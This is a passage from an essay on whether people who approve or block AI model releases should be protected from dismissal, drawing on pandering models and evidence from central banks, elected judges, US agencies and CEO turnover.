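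Published reasons let other people judge an overseer's work. The original trade commission statute required the commission to hold a hearing and write down its findings of fact before ordering a company to stop a practice, and the commission needed a court to enforce the order. A safety officer could record which test a model failed, by how much, and what evidence would change her mind. If the details were dangerous to publish, she could give the full version to the board or a regulator. She should also explain her approvals, because a complacent or captured overseer is more likely to approve a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one.

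One bad overseer can do less damage when several people make decisions together. If each of three members would misjudge one case in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be wrong in about one case in ten. The improvement would be smaller if all three had trained at the same companies and relied on the same tests. Rogoff suggests that group decisions may make policy harder to predict.

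The Congressional Research Service describes a stronger version, a supermajority rule under which a commission can act only if at least one member of the minority party agrees. This rule would make an AI oversight body more cautious if companies needed its approval before each release, because a deadlock would delay the model. But if companies could release a model unless the body voted to stop them, a deadlock would allow the release.

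Presidents can still influence protected officials without removing them. Sotomayor pointed out that presidents could choose the trade commission's chair and put pressure on its budget, and that its priorities changed noticeably between administrations even when its members had for-cause protection. A president can use these powers to correct a complacent overseer or to punish a careful one.

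## How the threat of dismissal changes a judgment about risk

The economics paper *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) shows when the threat of dismissal improves an official's decisions and when it makes them worse.

### The popular action and the right one

In the model, an official makes one decision in each of two periods. Each decision has two options, one of which is right for the public. The official knows which one is right. The public doesn't, but it thinks one option, the popular action, is more likely to be right, with a probability p of at least one half. The official shares the public's aims with probability π, also at least one half, and otherwise prefers whichever action is wrong for the public. The public can't tell which kind of official it has. If she is removable, it can replace her between the two periods with someone from the same pool.

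The official wants to make the decision she prefers and to keep her job. The model compares these motives using a number, δ, which is the value to her of staying in office for the second period divided by the value of making her preferred choice in the first. If δ is above 1, she would give up her preferred choice in the first period to keep the job.

Suppose the public must decide whether to keep an official before anyone learns whether her first decision was right. The public can then judge her only by which action she chose. Officials with the wrong aims prefer the unpopular action more often than other officials do, because it is usually the wrong one, so choosing it counts against an official even when she is right. If p is 60%, π is 80% and all officials follow their own preferences, an official who picks the unpopular action has only a 73% chance of sharing the public's aims. A replacement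 has an 80% chance, so the public should replace her. An official with a δ above 1 can predict this, so she panders by picking the popular action whatever she knows.

In the second period she has no job left to protect, so she follows her own aims. Over the two periods, a removable official who panders makes p + π right decisions on average, while an official with tenure makes 2π. Tenure is better when 2π > p + π, or π > p, which means the official is more likely to share the public's aims than the popular action is to be right.

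A safety officer's superior takes the role of the public, and the popular action is usually to release the model. Two hypothetical cases show how the answer can change. In the first, a new model behaves in a way nobody has seen before, so the superior's first guess is right only 60% of the time. The officer has an 80% chance of sharing the superior's aims. In the second, the company is making a small update to a familiar model. The superior's first guess is right 90% of the time, and the officer has a 70% chance of sharing the superior's aims.

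| Average number of right decisions out of two | New behavior (p = 60%, π = 80%) | Small update (p = 90%, π = 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer with tenure | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Removable officer who panders | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Superior decides alone | 1.2 | 1.8 |

In the second case, the superior does better with a removable officer than with a tenured one, but would do better still with no officer. Removability is never better than both alternatives, because its payoff, p + π, is always halfway between theirs, 2p and 2π. If the threat of dismissal is strong enough to make a safety officer pander, the company should either protect her from dismissal or make the decision without her.

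The result reverses if δ is below 1. The official then follows her own judgment even though she may lose her job, and the public can use her choice to help identify and remove officials with the wrong aims. Removability then always gives a better result than tenure, although in the first case it raises the average only from 1.6 to 1.63.

Maskin and Tirole's model complicates the argument for protecting people who make decisions about catastrophic risks from dismissal. In the model, the more an official cares about getting a particular decision right, the less likely she is to pander. Maskin and Tirole conclude that the most important decisions should go to removable officials, but that tenure works best for technical decisions whose results take a long time to appear. A decision to release an advanced AI model can be both important and technical, so their model doesn't settle which rule is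 better for it.

The threat of dismissal can also affect how hard an official tries to find out which decision is right. Suppose that making the right decision is worth 100 to her, keeping the job is worth 50, and the popular action is right 60% of the time. If she has to pay for her own information, she will spend up to 40 on it with tenure but only up to 20 without tenure, because information is worth less to her if acting on it might get her dismissed. A removable safety officer might therefore order fewer tests.

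### When the results come out in time

Officials have less reason to pander if the public may learn whether the first decision was right before it decides whether to keep them. Let q be the chance that the public learns this in time. Maskin and Tirole show that all officials can still pander if δ(1 − 2q) is above 1, but officials of both kinds make the right decision if δq is above 1. If δ is 2, for example, full pandering is possible only when q is below 25%, and all officials make the right decision when q is above 50%. Between those values, officials who share the public's aims follow their own judgment, and the others sometimes make the right decision to keep their jobs.

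If feedback is fast enough, a removable official makes 1 + π right decisions on average (1.8 in the first case above), more than a tenured one. But officials with the wrong aims behave well while the threat of dismissal lasts, so the public keeps them and learns their aims later.

Officials can pander even when they have the right aims. In a 2001 model by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, officials differ in talent and want to look talented. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) gives a worked example. The popular action is right 60% of the time. Half of officials are experts who always know the right answer, and the rest get a signal that is right 75% of the time. If every official did what she thought best, voters would put the chance that she is an expert at 52% after a popular decision and 47% after an unpopular one. That small gap is enough to sway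 a non-expert who badly wants to keep her job toward the popular action. But when her signal favors the unpopular action, that action is right 67% of the time, so pandering ignores useful information.

Gersen and Stephenson think the same thing can happen between a president and the heads of agencies. It could also happen between a safety officer and a chief executive who both sincerely want to avoid accidents. They add that officials sometimes take bold, unconventional action for the sake of appearances. A safety officer who has never blocked anything might hold back a harmless model to show that she is doing her job.

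Shotts has used Earl Warren, the governor of California, as an example. According to Snyder (2011), Warren denounced a proposal to make university faculty sign loyalty oaths. Seven months later, facing a difficult election and a frightened public, he proposed an oath for all state employees. His later writings show that he expected it to be ineffective.

### Visible delay and invisible harm

Safety officers get lopsided feedback. If an officer approves a model that goes on to cause serious harm, people may well find out. If she blocks it, her superior sees the lost sales at once, but nobody sees any accident she prevented. Further tests might confirm that she was right, or a rival might release a similar model with bad results, but often she will have no proof.

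Snyder describes a later model by Shotts and Scott Ashworth in which voters keep an official who took the popular action unless someone proves him wrong, but keep one who took the unpopular action only if someone proves him right. If the truth is unlikely to come out, the popular action is safer for the official even when it is probably a mistake.

Disaster policy offers some evidence. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) estimated that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $15 of damage, but found that US voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief and not on preparedness. However, when Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked people directly about prevention, in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, they found strong support for it. In their surveys, 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, according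 to Georgia Tech's summary, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may hear less about prevention, since relief follows a disaster that is already in the news. They also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. If the same is true inside companies, a chief executive could value safety and still punish the people who provide it, and a safety officer could pander to a preference the chief executive doesn't have.

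### How far the threat moves a safety officer

In an invented example, a safety officer must block or approve a model that may cause a serious accident. She correctly estimates that a delay would do the public 1 point of damage and an accident 20 points. If she did not fear for her job, she would block the model whenever the risk of an accident was above 1 in 20, or 5%.

She would lose 10 points if she were dismissed. Her superior dislikes delay, and there is a 20% chance he will dismiss her if she blocks the model. If she approves it and an accident follows, there is a 50% chance he will trace the accident to her and dismiss her. When the risk of an accident is 10%, her chance of dismissal is therefore 20% if she blocks the model and 5% if she approves it.

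If she blocks the model, she now expects to lose 3 points, 1 from the delay and 2 from a one-in-five chance of losing 10. If she approves it, she expects to lose 25 points multiplied by the risk of an accident. She will block it only if the risk is above 3/25, or 12%. So she will approve a model with a 10% risk, even though she believes the expected damage from approving it is twice that from the delay.

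In general, if b is her chance of dismissal after blocking and a is her chance of dismissal after an accident, she blocks when the risk is above:

(1 + 10b) / (20 + 10a)

Now suppose her superior fears accidents more than delay, so he will never dismiss her for blocking a model but will certainly dismiss her after an accident. Her threshold falls to 1/30, or about 3.3%, and she blocks some models that she thinks the public would be better off having.

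The shift toward caution is much smaller than the shift toward approval, because a punishment that follows only a rare accident has little effect on the official. If her superior were certain to dismiss her for blocking a release and never dismissed her after an accident, her risk threshold for blocking a release would rise to 55%. To make her far too cautious, he would have to punish approvals that turn out well. If she faced a 10% chance of dismissal even after a harmless release, she would never have a reason to approve anything.

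The threat leaves her threshold at 5% only if b, her chance of dismissal after a delay, is one-twentieth of a, her chance of dismissal after an accident. This is also the ratio of the loss from a delay to the loss from an accident. Defenders of removal at will could say that a good superior would aim for roughly this ratio. But if the chance of dismissal after an accident were 50%, he would have to keep the chance after a delay down to 2.5%, even though he sees every delay and almost no accidents.

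An officer protected from dismissal sets the threshold by her own values, which could also be wrong. If she gave delay only a fifth of its proper weight, she would block anything with a risk above 1%. The delay-averse superior's threat to dismiss her would then raise her threshold, as it should be, but too far, to 8.8%.

Better information about results may not solve this. Maskin and Tirole treat both kinds of mistake as equally harmful, but Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, found that when one mistake is worse than the other, letting an expert's overseer see the consequences of a decision can leave the overseer worse off. An expert who will be judged on results has more reason to choose whatever is most likely to prove correct. A model with a 10% risk of an accident will probably turn out to be harmless, so an officer who wants a good record has reason to approve it,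 although in this example an accident would be bad enough that she ought to block it.

Aghion and Jackson (2014), in *Inducing Leaders to Take Risky Decisions*, describe how the threat of dismissal can instead discourage a leader from taking risks. In their model, a risky action gives evidence of the leader's competence, while a safe one reveals nothing. If her superiors decide each period whether to keep her, she avoids risks so that they never learn she is incompetent. Their example is General George McClellan, whom Abraham Lincoln relieved of command for failing to use his army. Blocking a model could be a safety officer's safe action, but only if her superior doesn't hold the delay against her. This seems more likely at a public body whose minister would be blamed for an accident than at a company that loses sales because of the delay.

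One of Aghion and Jackson's remedies is probation followed by permanent tenure, which risks keeping an incompetent leader. Another is to dismiss leaders at random after they choose the safe action, which risks losing competent ones who were right to choose it. The 20% threat in the example above applies this second remedy to a safety officer.

### What the models leave out

In most of these models, only one party can dismiss the decision-maker. Maskin and Tirole chose to study elections partly because they would otherwise have had to model what supervisors want and believe. A safety officer may answer to both a chief executive who wants speed and a board that fears a scandal, and the pressures from their threats of dismissal would cancel out only by luck.

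Sharing the decision may help. Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari (2024), in *The Unelected Hand?*, found that good politicians lose their reason to pander when unelected officials have a lot of influence over policy. Too much influence is dangerous because some of those officials serve special interests. By analogy, a protected safety officer with a real say over releases might make it easier for a removable chief executive to resist investors.

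Officials also care about their reputations with people who can't dismiss them, so a rule against dismissal would not remove reputational pressure by itself. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2007) models a regulated company that publicizes its regulator's mistakes when she has been too tough and keeps quiet when she has been too generous. Less able regulators then lean toward generosity to hide their mistakes from future employers and colleagues. Leaver tested this on US state commissions that regulate electricity prices. Longer terms were associated with more price reviews when companies' costs were falling, and each extra year of term was associated with the average household saving about $20 a year.

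For AI, the most serious omission from the theoretical models is disagreement about what the evidence means. They assume that one action is right and that good enough feedback will show which. Suppose the officer puts the risk of an accident at 10%, her superior puts it at 2%, and an AI model should be blocked if the risk is above 5%. On their own estimates, she should block it and he should release it, and neither is pandering or incompetent. If he releases it and nothing happens, someone who began undecided between them should now give him only a 52% chance of being right. Even after ten harmless releases of similar models, that person should still give the officer a 30% chance of having been right. Her superior may sincerely conclude much sooner that she is bad at her job.

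## What protected tenure has done in central banks, agencies and watchdogs

Models can show how the threat of dismissal might change an official's decisions, but not how much it does in practice. Central banks are a good first place to look for evidence, because almost everyone wants low and stable inflation and governments measure it regularly. Researchers can therefore study both whether protected central bankers resist politicians and whether prices are more stable when they do.

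### Central bank laws and central bank governors

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti compared central bank laws with inflation in up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They scored each law from 0 to 1 on 16 criteria and combined the scores into an index of legal independence. On dismissal, a law scored 1 if it had no provision for dismissing the governor, 0.83 if it allowed dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 0 if the executive could dismiss the governor unconditionally.

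Among the 21 industrial countries, those with more legally independent central banks had lower inflation. West Germany's law scored 0.69 for independence in the 1980s and Norway's scored 0.17. The estimate implies that a gap of that size is associated with annual inflation about three percentage points lower. In the 51 developing countries, legal independence made no measurable difference to inflation.

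This is weak evidence for protecting governors from dismissal, though. The dismissal rule makes up only a twentieth of the index, and Cukierman and colleagues found that limits on lending to the government accounted for the result in industrial countries. The rules on appointing and dismissing the governor did not help explain inflation. Perhaps a bank that can't lend freely to the government keeps prices stable whoever runs it. If so, an AI company might gain more from a firm rule about which models it may release than from protecting the person who applies the rule.

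Cukierman and colleagues also counted how often each country changed its governor, because practice can differ a lot from the law. Argentina's law gave governors four-year terms, but by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about 13 months on average. Across all countries, the legal term and the decade together explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover.

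In developing countries, faster turnover of central bank governors was associated with higher inflation. By one estimate, a country with 11% inflation that went from replacing its governor every five years to every two years could expect inflation of about 23%. But low turnover doesn't prove independence, because a governor who does what the government wants may keep the job for decades. Iceland changed governors about once in 29 years and had the highest inflation of the industrial countries.

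A bigger problem is that governors can lose their jobs because of high inflation. Cukierman and colleagues found that turnover in one decade predicted inflation in the next, and also that inflation predicted turnover. In *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007), Dreher, de Haan and Sturm studied 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that governors were more likely to lose their jobs when inflation was high, when the political system was unstable and when elections took place. Once they allowed for the effect of inflation on turnover, turnover no longer helped explain inflation.

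In *Inflation in Developing Countries*, a 2001 study, the link between turnover and inflation often disappeared after the researchers controlled for other differences between countries. Where the link survived, it was only because the sample included countries with high inflation.

A count of departures includes both central bank governors who resisted the government and those who did the job badly. Defenders of removal at will would say that a governor who has let prices run out of control ought to go. To learn what protection does, researchers need to know why each governor left.

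### When politics forces a governor out

Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2010), in *When is a central bank governor replaced?*, looked only at governors who left before their legal terms ended. Political instability and elections again made an early exit more likely, as did a high ratio of private credit to national income. The paper did not single out inflation as a factor. This suggests that many early exits had more to do with politics than performance.

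In *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) also classified the motives behind changes of governor. They collected 132 such changes at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. If a governor left early, or the press reported friction with the government or a political choice of successor, all three researchers read the coverage and judged whether politics explained the change.

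One example is Raghuram Rajan, who left the Reserve Bank of India in 2016 after a series of public attacks. For two decades every governor had received a two-year extension after an initial three-year term, but Rajan did not. A for-cause rule would not have helped him, because his term had ended.

Bolhuis and colleagues then compared countries after political changes of governor with countries that had none at the time, adjusting for earlier economic trends. Short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose, and the economy grew faster for a while. If the new governor held unorthodox views, such as wanting to coordinate with the finance ministry, forecasters' long-term inflation expectations rose within two years by about one percentage point more than in the comparison group. Expectations did not move if the new governor was orthodox.

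This is probably the best evidence that political interference makes an expert body's decisions worse as well as less independent. The researchers found no improvement in expected long-term growth to offset the loss of credibility. The main weakness is that a government willing to force out its governor may be changing other policies too, though Bolhuis and colleagues checked that expectations of looser budgets did not explain the result. Most of the advanced economies in their data also had no political changes of governor, so the evidence comes mainly from a handful of emerging markets.

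They also found that long-term inflation expectations overshot the official target by about one percentage point in countries where most changes of governor were political. The legal measures of independence showed no such pattern. One reason may be that governments take more care to appoint a friendly governor when they can't easily dismiss one. Research they cite found that appointments have become more political over time.

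### Judges who face a vote

Most American states make trial judges stand for re-election, which gives researchers thousands of similar decisions to study. They can compare the sentences a judge gives soon after winning a term with those the same judge gives shortly before the next vote.

Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, studied 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Judges there face a yes-or-no vote every ten years, without an opponent, and rarely lose. Even so, judges about to face the vote gave sentences about three months longer than judges who had just won a term. The median sentence was about a year. Huber and Gordon controlled for the recommended sentence, the defendant, the type of plea and the individual judge. They estimated that the effect added between 1,818 and 2,705 years of prison in total.

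Their explanation is that voters hear about a lenient sentence when a released offender commits another crime, but rarely learn that a sentence was too harsh. A single well-publicized mistake can end a judge's career, so judges lean toward harsher sentences, where voters are less likely to notice a mistake. Safety officers get similarly lopsided feedback.

Berdejó and Yuchtman (2013), in *Crime, punishment, and politics*, found a similar pattern in Washington State, where judges serve four-year terms. Their main sample was 18,447 serious cases from 1995 to 2006. Sentences were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning, and judges went above the recommended range 50% more often.

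Berdejó and Yuchtman ran several checks that make other explanations unlikely. Judges who were about to retire, and had no vote to fear, did not become harsher. Sentences for less serious crimes, which newspapers mostly ignore, did not follow the election cycle. The jump came at the end of the judges' own election cycles, not those of other officials.

However, the pattern does not appear in every state. Dippel and Poyker (2021), in *Rules Versus Norms*, gathered sentencing data from ten states and found statistically significant sentencing cycles in only three states that earlier researchers had studied: Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina. The best predictor of the differences was whether sitting judges usually faced a challenger, which Dippel and Poyker attribute to local norms about whether challenging a judge is acceptable. The formal election rules did not explain the differences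 well.

That explanation is tentative because it rests on only ten states. Challengers were about as common in Kentucky and Tennessee as in Washington, yet neither Kentucky nor Tennessee had a significant cycle. Still, the explanation fits the idea that a formal power to remove someone matters less than whether that person expects anyone to use it.

The sentencing studies are good evidence that the threat of losing office can change decisions. Some of those decisions must be wrong, because the right sentence for a robbery can't depend on the date of the judge's next election. But the studies can't show whether judges do better early or late in their terms, because they don't establish the right sentence for any crime.

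Huber and Gordon also describe an experiment that gives some reason to trust the early sentences more. Almost everyone who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one, but far fewer of those who read a fuller account of the court proceedings thought the sentence too lenient. If judges become harsher to please voters who have read only the newspaper, they are deferring to people who know less about the case than they do.

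### For-cause clauses in US agencies

Researchers have found the effects of removal clauses harder to measure in US agencies, partly because the agencies differ in so many other ways. In *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, Datla and Revesz (2013) compared the statutes of independent and executive agencies on seven features, including removal protection, fixed terms, seats for both parties and the power to go to court. They found no feature shared by every supposedly independent agency, and the SEC, for example, has no removal clause.

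Datla and Revesz conclude that agencies lie on a spectrum from more to less independent. A removal clause makes an agency more independent, but so does control over its own budget or lawsuits. David Lewis and Jennifer Selin similarly argue that an agency's responsiveness to politicians depends on who may appoint and remove its leaders and on whether politicians can review its decisions.

Few studies have directly tested how agencies behave. *Testing the Independence Hypothesis* (Jones, Lindley and Smith, 2025) found only two earlier ones, with differing results. Neal Devins and David Lewis surveyed agency leaders and found that independent agencies were not especially expert, influential or independent compared with ordinary ones. Roberta Romano compared four independent agencies and linked the unusually strong insulation of one, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to less transparency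 and less public accountability. Neither study separates the effect of the removal clause from the effects of an agency's other features.

Jones and colleagues tried to isolate that effect using a court ruling. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the for-cause protection of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose five members oversee the auditors of public companies. The SEC, which appoints the members, could then remove them at will. The researchers compared early departures from this board with those from seven similar agencies whose members kept their protection. Their data cover 141 terms from 2002 to 2023, including 25 at the accounting board.

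The ruling made no detectable difference for eight years. From June 2018 to March 2023, the risk that a board member would leave early was 373% higher than would otherwise have been expected. Jones and colleagues think that both parties at first wanted to leave the board alone, so the legal protection added nothing. Once the board became a partisan issue, the SEC had a reason to use its new power.

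Only seven members left early after the ruling, and the researchers count resignations together with dismissals. They also measured only who left, so the result doesn't show how good the board's decisions were. But if they are right, removal protection can look unnecessary for years and then suddenly matter. An AI company that has never dismissed a safety officer over a delay may not have faced a costly enough delay.

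Other cases fit this account. In 2020 and 2021, the Supreme Court ended removal protection for the heads of some agencies led by one person. President Biden soon dismissed the heads of the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Social Security Administration. Both were already in office when he became president, so the protection had probably delayed their departure.

Politicians have other ways to control a protected body. Devins and Lewis argue that as the parties have grown further apart, agency heads from the president's party have become less likely to disagree with him. Brian Feinstein and David Zaring found that as chairs took over more of their commissions' power, more commissioners resigned, which looks much like constructive dismissal.

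### Protection by convention

Custom may protect an official when a statute doesn't. The law requires cause to remove a Federal Reserve governor from the board, but not to take away the chair's title. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argued in 2013 that a strong unwritten norm protected the chair from losing that title. On this view, presidents left the chair in place because they expected a political and financial backlash.

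The SEC has long been independent without a removal clause, which is also evidence that norms can protect officials even when the law doesn't. Dippel and Poyker's study of judges offers some further evidence, since a norm against challenging sitting judges could protect them even in a state with regular elections.

Convention can also shorten an official's time in office. Argentina's central bank governors resigned by tradition, and some American commissioners have customarily left when the other party won the presidency.

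A convention is weak mainly because it depends on the person it is supposed to restrain. In January 2025 President Trump demanded the resignations of three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and dismissed two members of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Neither body had an express removal clause, although people had traditionally regarded the privacy board as independent.

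The Congressional Research Service reports that Trump has also dismissed dozens of commissioners covered by for-cause clauses, mostly on the theory that the clauses were unconstitutional. The clauses gave these officials grounds to sue, and members of at least eight agencies did. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, most such officials probably no longer have those grounds.

Conventions against removal are probably even weaker in AI companies. The Federal Reserve's convention developed over decades, and investors would react badly to a breach. Most safety officers hold jobs that did not exist ten years ago, and few investors would notice if one of them left.

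### Inspectors general

Inspectors general audit and investigate federal departments from the inside. The president may dismiss one for any lawful reason, without proof of misconduct, but the law requires him to send Congress his reasons 30 days in advance. Aaron Nielson and Christopher Walker argue that such a duty to explain can deter removals, especially at agencies that get little public attention.

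Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general on his fifth day in office in 2025, with immediate effect. In September of that year Judge Ana Reyes, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that he had broken the law requiring 30 days' notice. She still refused to reinstate the eight who had sued, because he could then give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

Her reasoning shows that a notice rule does little if the dismissal takes effect anyway. Thirty days would have let an inspector general finish a report or warn Congress about an investigation, and a later ruling could not restore that time. The 90-day delay suggested earlier for dismissing safety officers would avoid this problem, because an officer's holds on releases would stay in force until the delay ended.

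The dismissals are clear evidence that the notice rule failed to protect these officials. It is harder to tell whether audits became worse. A new inspector general might publish fewer critical reports because she is timid, because she has chosen different subjects, or because the department has improved.

### Two safety regulators in 2025

The Consumer Product Safety Commission sets safety standards for household goods and oversees recalls. In May 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, although the statute allowed removal only for cause. A district court reinstated them in June, and the Supreme Court suspended that order in July.

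The dismissals turned a Democratic majority into a Republican one, so they could change the commission's decisions even if the remaining members felt no pressure. A study of the results would have to separate this change in membership from any effect of fear of dismissal. Recall counts would not show whether the commission's work had improved or worsened, since a drop could mean safer products or weaker enforcement.

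In June 2025 Trump also dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. Hanson's term had four years left, and he too had for-cause protection. His dismissal may have made his colleagues more careful not to displease the president, but this would be hard to prove, because three weeks earlier Trump had ordered the commission to set deadlines of at most 18 months for decisions on new reactors. That order alone might explain any faster approvals.

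Faster approval could also be an improvement. Many people thought the commission was too slow, and a shorter review is worse only if it misses something important. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that a less careful commission could go decades without one.

### Applying this evidence to AI

The central bank studies offer some evidence about the quality of decisions because people broadly agree on what central banks should achieve. AI safety has no measure comparable to the inflation rate. A year without a serious accident might mean that a company judged its risks well, was lucky, or held back several models that were harmless. The central bank studies therefore don't show that protected safety officers would make better decisions.

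The sentencing studies are easier to apply because they can detect outside pressure without anyone knowing the right decision. A company could check whether its safety officer approves more models as her contract comes up for renewal, as Huber and Gordon checked whether judges became harsher before a vote.

There are too few AI model releases for a study as large as Berdejó and Yuchtman's, which had 18,447 serious cases. If a dozen companies each released a major model every 110 days, they would together make about 40 release decisions a year and need more than 450 years to reach that number.

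Researchers would have more data if they studied smaller judgments. A safety officer might rate the severity of hundreds of test results before a single release. The company could send a random sample of those results, without her ratings, to an outside reviewer it can't dismiss. If her ratings became milder than the reviewer's whenever a release date approached, the board would have some evidence that she was under pressure.

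To test her judgment, the board could ask her to forecast events whose outcomes will soon be known. Before each release, she might estimate the probability that outside testers will get around a particular safeguard within 30 days. After a hundred such forecasts, the board could check whether the events she called 20% likely happened about 20% of the time. The board would still learn little about her judgment of catastrophic risks, for which nobody has a comparable record.

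## What job protection has done among company chiefs and directors

Company boards have decided thousands of times whether to keep a chief executive, and daily share prices show how investors rate the results. Researchers therefore have far more data on companies than on safety regulators. Most of the chief executives they study have no legal right to keep the job, but boards seldom dismiss them.

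### How often boards dismiss chief executives

*Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) reports that boards of large US companies dismiss roughly 2% of their chief executives each year. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) puts the figure at roughly 3%.

Both depend on how researchers decide which departures were dismissals, since companies don't have to give the real reason. Jenter and Lewellen used Robert Parrino's popular 1997 method. It first counts a departure as forced if the press reports that the board fired the chief executive or that she left under pressure. It then adds executives under 60 who left without a reason such as illness or another job, or who retired with less than six months' notice. Finally, it excludes cases with a convincing innocent explanation or in which the executive stayed on as chairman.

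Researchers often classify the same CEO departure differently. Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms*, classified 4,141 departures between 2000 and 2018. They counted 870 dismissals for job performance and 153 for personal conduct, together about a quarter of the total. When they compared their data with three earlier datasets, the classifications differed in 10% to 25% of cases. For example, one dataset listed Ray Irani's departure as head of Occidental Petroleum as voluntary because he stepped down at 75 and stayed on as chairman. But large investors had been demanding change, and Gentry and colleagues think he negotiated his exit under pressure.

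More recent counts are higher. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* estimates that about 40% of departures were forced, using a score based on clues such as short notice and a falling share price. This scoring method may explain some of the difference.

Jenter and Lewellen also tried to avoid classifying departures at all. They assumed that chief executives of the best-performing companies leave for reasons unrelated to performance, such as age. If chief executives of worse performers leave more often, poor performance probably explains the extra departures. The estimated chance that poor performance causes a departure is:

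(T − B) / (1 − B)

Each year, 18.7% of chief executives left in the worst-performing tenth of companies, compared with 7.7% in the best-performing tenth, so poor performance caused about 12% of the worst performers' chief executives to leave each year. Across all companies, poor performance caused 4.4% of chief executives to leave each year, or 38% of all departures. A second method, which allows for some performance-related departures even among the best companies, raised that share to 55%.

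Some of these executives chose to leave, so the count includes more than dismissals, but it does suggest that the usual counts miss many quiet dismissals. Departures depended on share performance over the previous three or four years, and older results made no difference. A chief executive who spends heavily on safety work that pays off in year six may therefore get little credit for it from the board.

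### Why so few?

Taylor modeled a board that gradually learns how able its chief executive is and weighs the gain from replacing her against the cost. He then asked how large that cost would have to be to explain a dismissal rate of 2%. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, boards behaved as if a dismissal cost $1.3 billion, but the cost to the company, including severance, recruitment and disruption, was only about $300 million. Taylor attributes the other $1 billion to entrenchment, because directors dislike the stress of a dismissal and may lose a friend or ally. His model predicts that without entrenchment, boards would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year and shares would be worth 3% more.

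The dollar figures are uncertain. In his summary, Taylor says only that boards acted as if dismissing a chief executive cost at least $200 million. If many apparently voluntary departures were really dismissals, as Jenter and Lewellen's results suggest, boards are less reluctant to dismiss chief executives than he inferred.

Taylor found almost no entrenchment in the larger half of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. He suggested that directors there have a higher public profile and more reason to care about their reputations. But concern for reputation can also discourage dismissals. Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025) reports a Swiss study in which directors who forced out a chief executive typically lost board seats within five years, mostly at the same company. A director who votes to remove a popular head of an AI company over safety may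 risk her own board seat.

Some entrenchment may be good for shareholders. Taylor points out that able people might turn down a job they could easily lose, especially since dismissed chief executives who find another company to run usually end up at a much smaller one. His 3% estimate doesn't include this effect because he assumes the same people would still take the job.

Jenter and Lewellen followed 412 chief executives who were in office at the end of a period of corporate misconduct, such as false accounting. Over the next five years, these executives left at a rate of 21% a year, compared with 12% in other years. At companies with very high returns, however, misconduct had no significant effect on departures. Jenter and Lewellen conclude that boards "appear willing to forgive misconduct if firm performance is sufficiently high".

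A list of grounds for dismissal may not discipline the head of a successful AI company. A for-cause rule defines when the board may dismiss her but gives it no motive to do so, and directors have a strong reason not to look for cause when the company's value is doubling every year.

### What the contracts promise

Fewer than half of S&P 500 chief executives have a comprehensive written employment agreement, according to *Explicit versus Implicit Contracts* (Gillan, Hartzell and Parrino, 2009). Written agreements are more common, and run longer, when the relationship is less certain to last and the executive would lose more if it ended early. This makes sense if the contract is a form of insurance, which an executive joining a troubled company needs more than one with a safe job.

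The contracts typically cover a fixed period, allow renewal and provide severance pay if the company ends them early. When the bookseller Barnes & Noble hired Ronald Boire in 2015, it gave him a three-year contract with an option for two more years. The contracts usually define contractual cause narrowly, as a serious crime, fraud, deliberate misconduct or a refusal to do the job. Poor judgment doesn't normally count, so a company that dismisses an honest chief executive for carelessness about risk owes severance.

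A dismissed chief executive's severance is often two or three times her annual salary and bonus, which is a small sum for a large company. Severance of $30 million would be a tenth of the real cost of a dismissal in Taylor's model, so severance alone is unlikely to explain why boards hesitate to dismiss chief executives.

Job protection gives both the company and the executive a reason to hide a forced departure. Gentry and colleagues quote earlier researchers who found that many companies describe a forced departure as voluntary so that the executive can keep her severance. If an AI company pushed out its chief executive in a dispute over safety, it might therefore announce only that she was leaving to spend time on other things.

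### Protection and risk-taking

A contract can also delay a dismissal. Cziraki and Groen-Xu (2019), in *CEO Turnover and Volatility under Long-Term Employment Contracts*, collected 3,954 fixed-term contracts and found that when little time remained on a contract, chief executives were more likely to leave and their departures depended more on performance. Boards seem to accept worse results in the first year of a contract than in the last.

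The same chief executive also ran a riskier company when she had more time left on her contract. Comparing each executive with herself strengthens the study, because bold people might simply negotiate longer contracts. Cziraki and Groen-Xu found that the pattern was similar for short and long contracts and did not depend on which executives or companies survived. They attribute it to a secure executive's ability to start long projects whose value will go up and down before they pay off.

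An earlier version of the research, Cziraki and Xu's *CEO Job Security and Risk-Taking*, estimated that the volatility of a company's share returns fell by 0.17 percentage points when the risk of dismissal rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between companies. The fall came mostly from lower investment, and changes in pay or borrowing did not explain it. The effect is small but fits Aghion and Jackson's theory that leaders who fear dismissal avoid risky actions.

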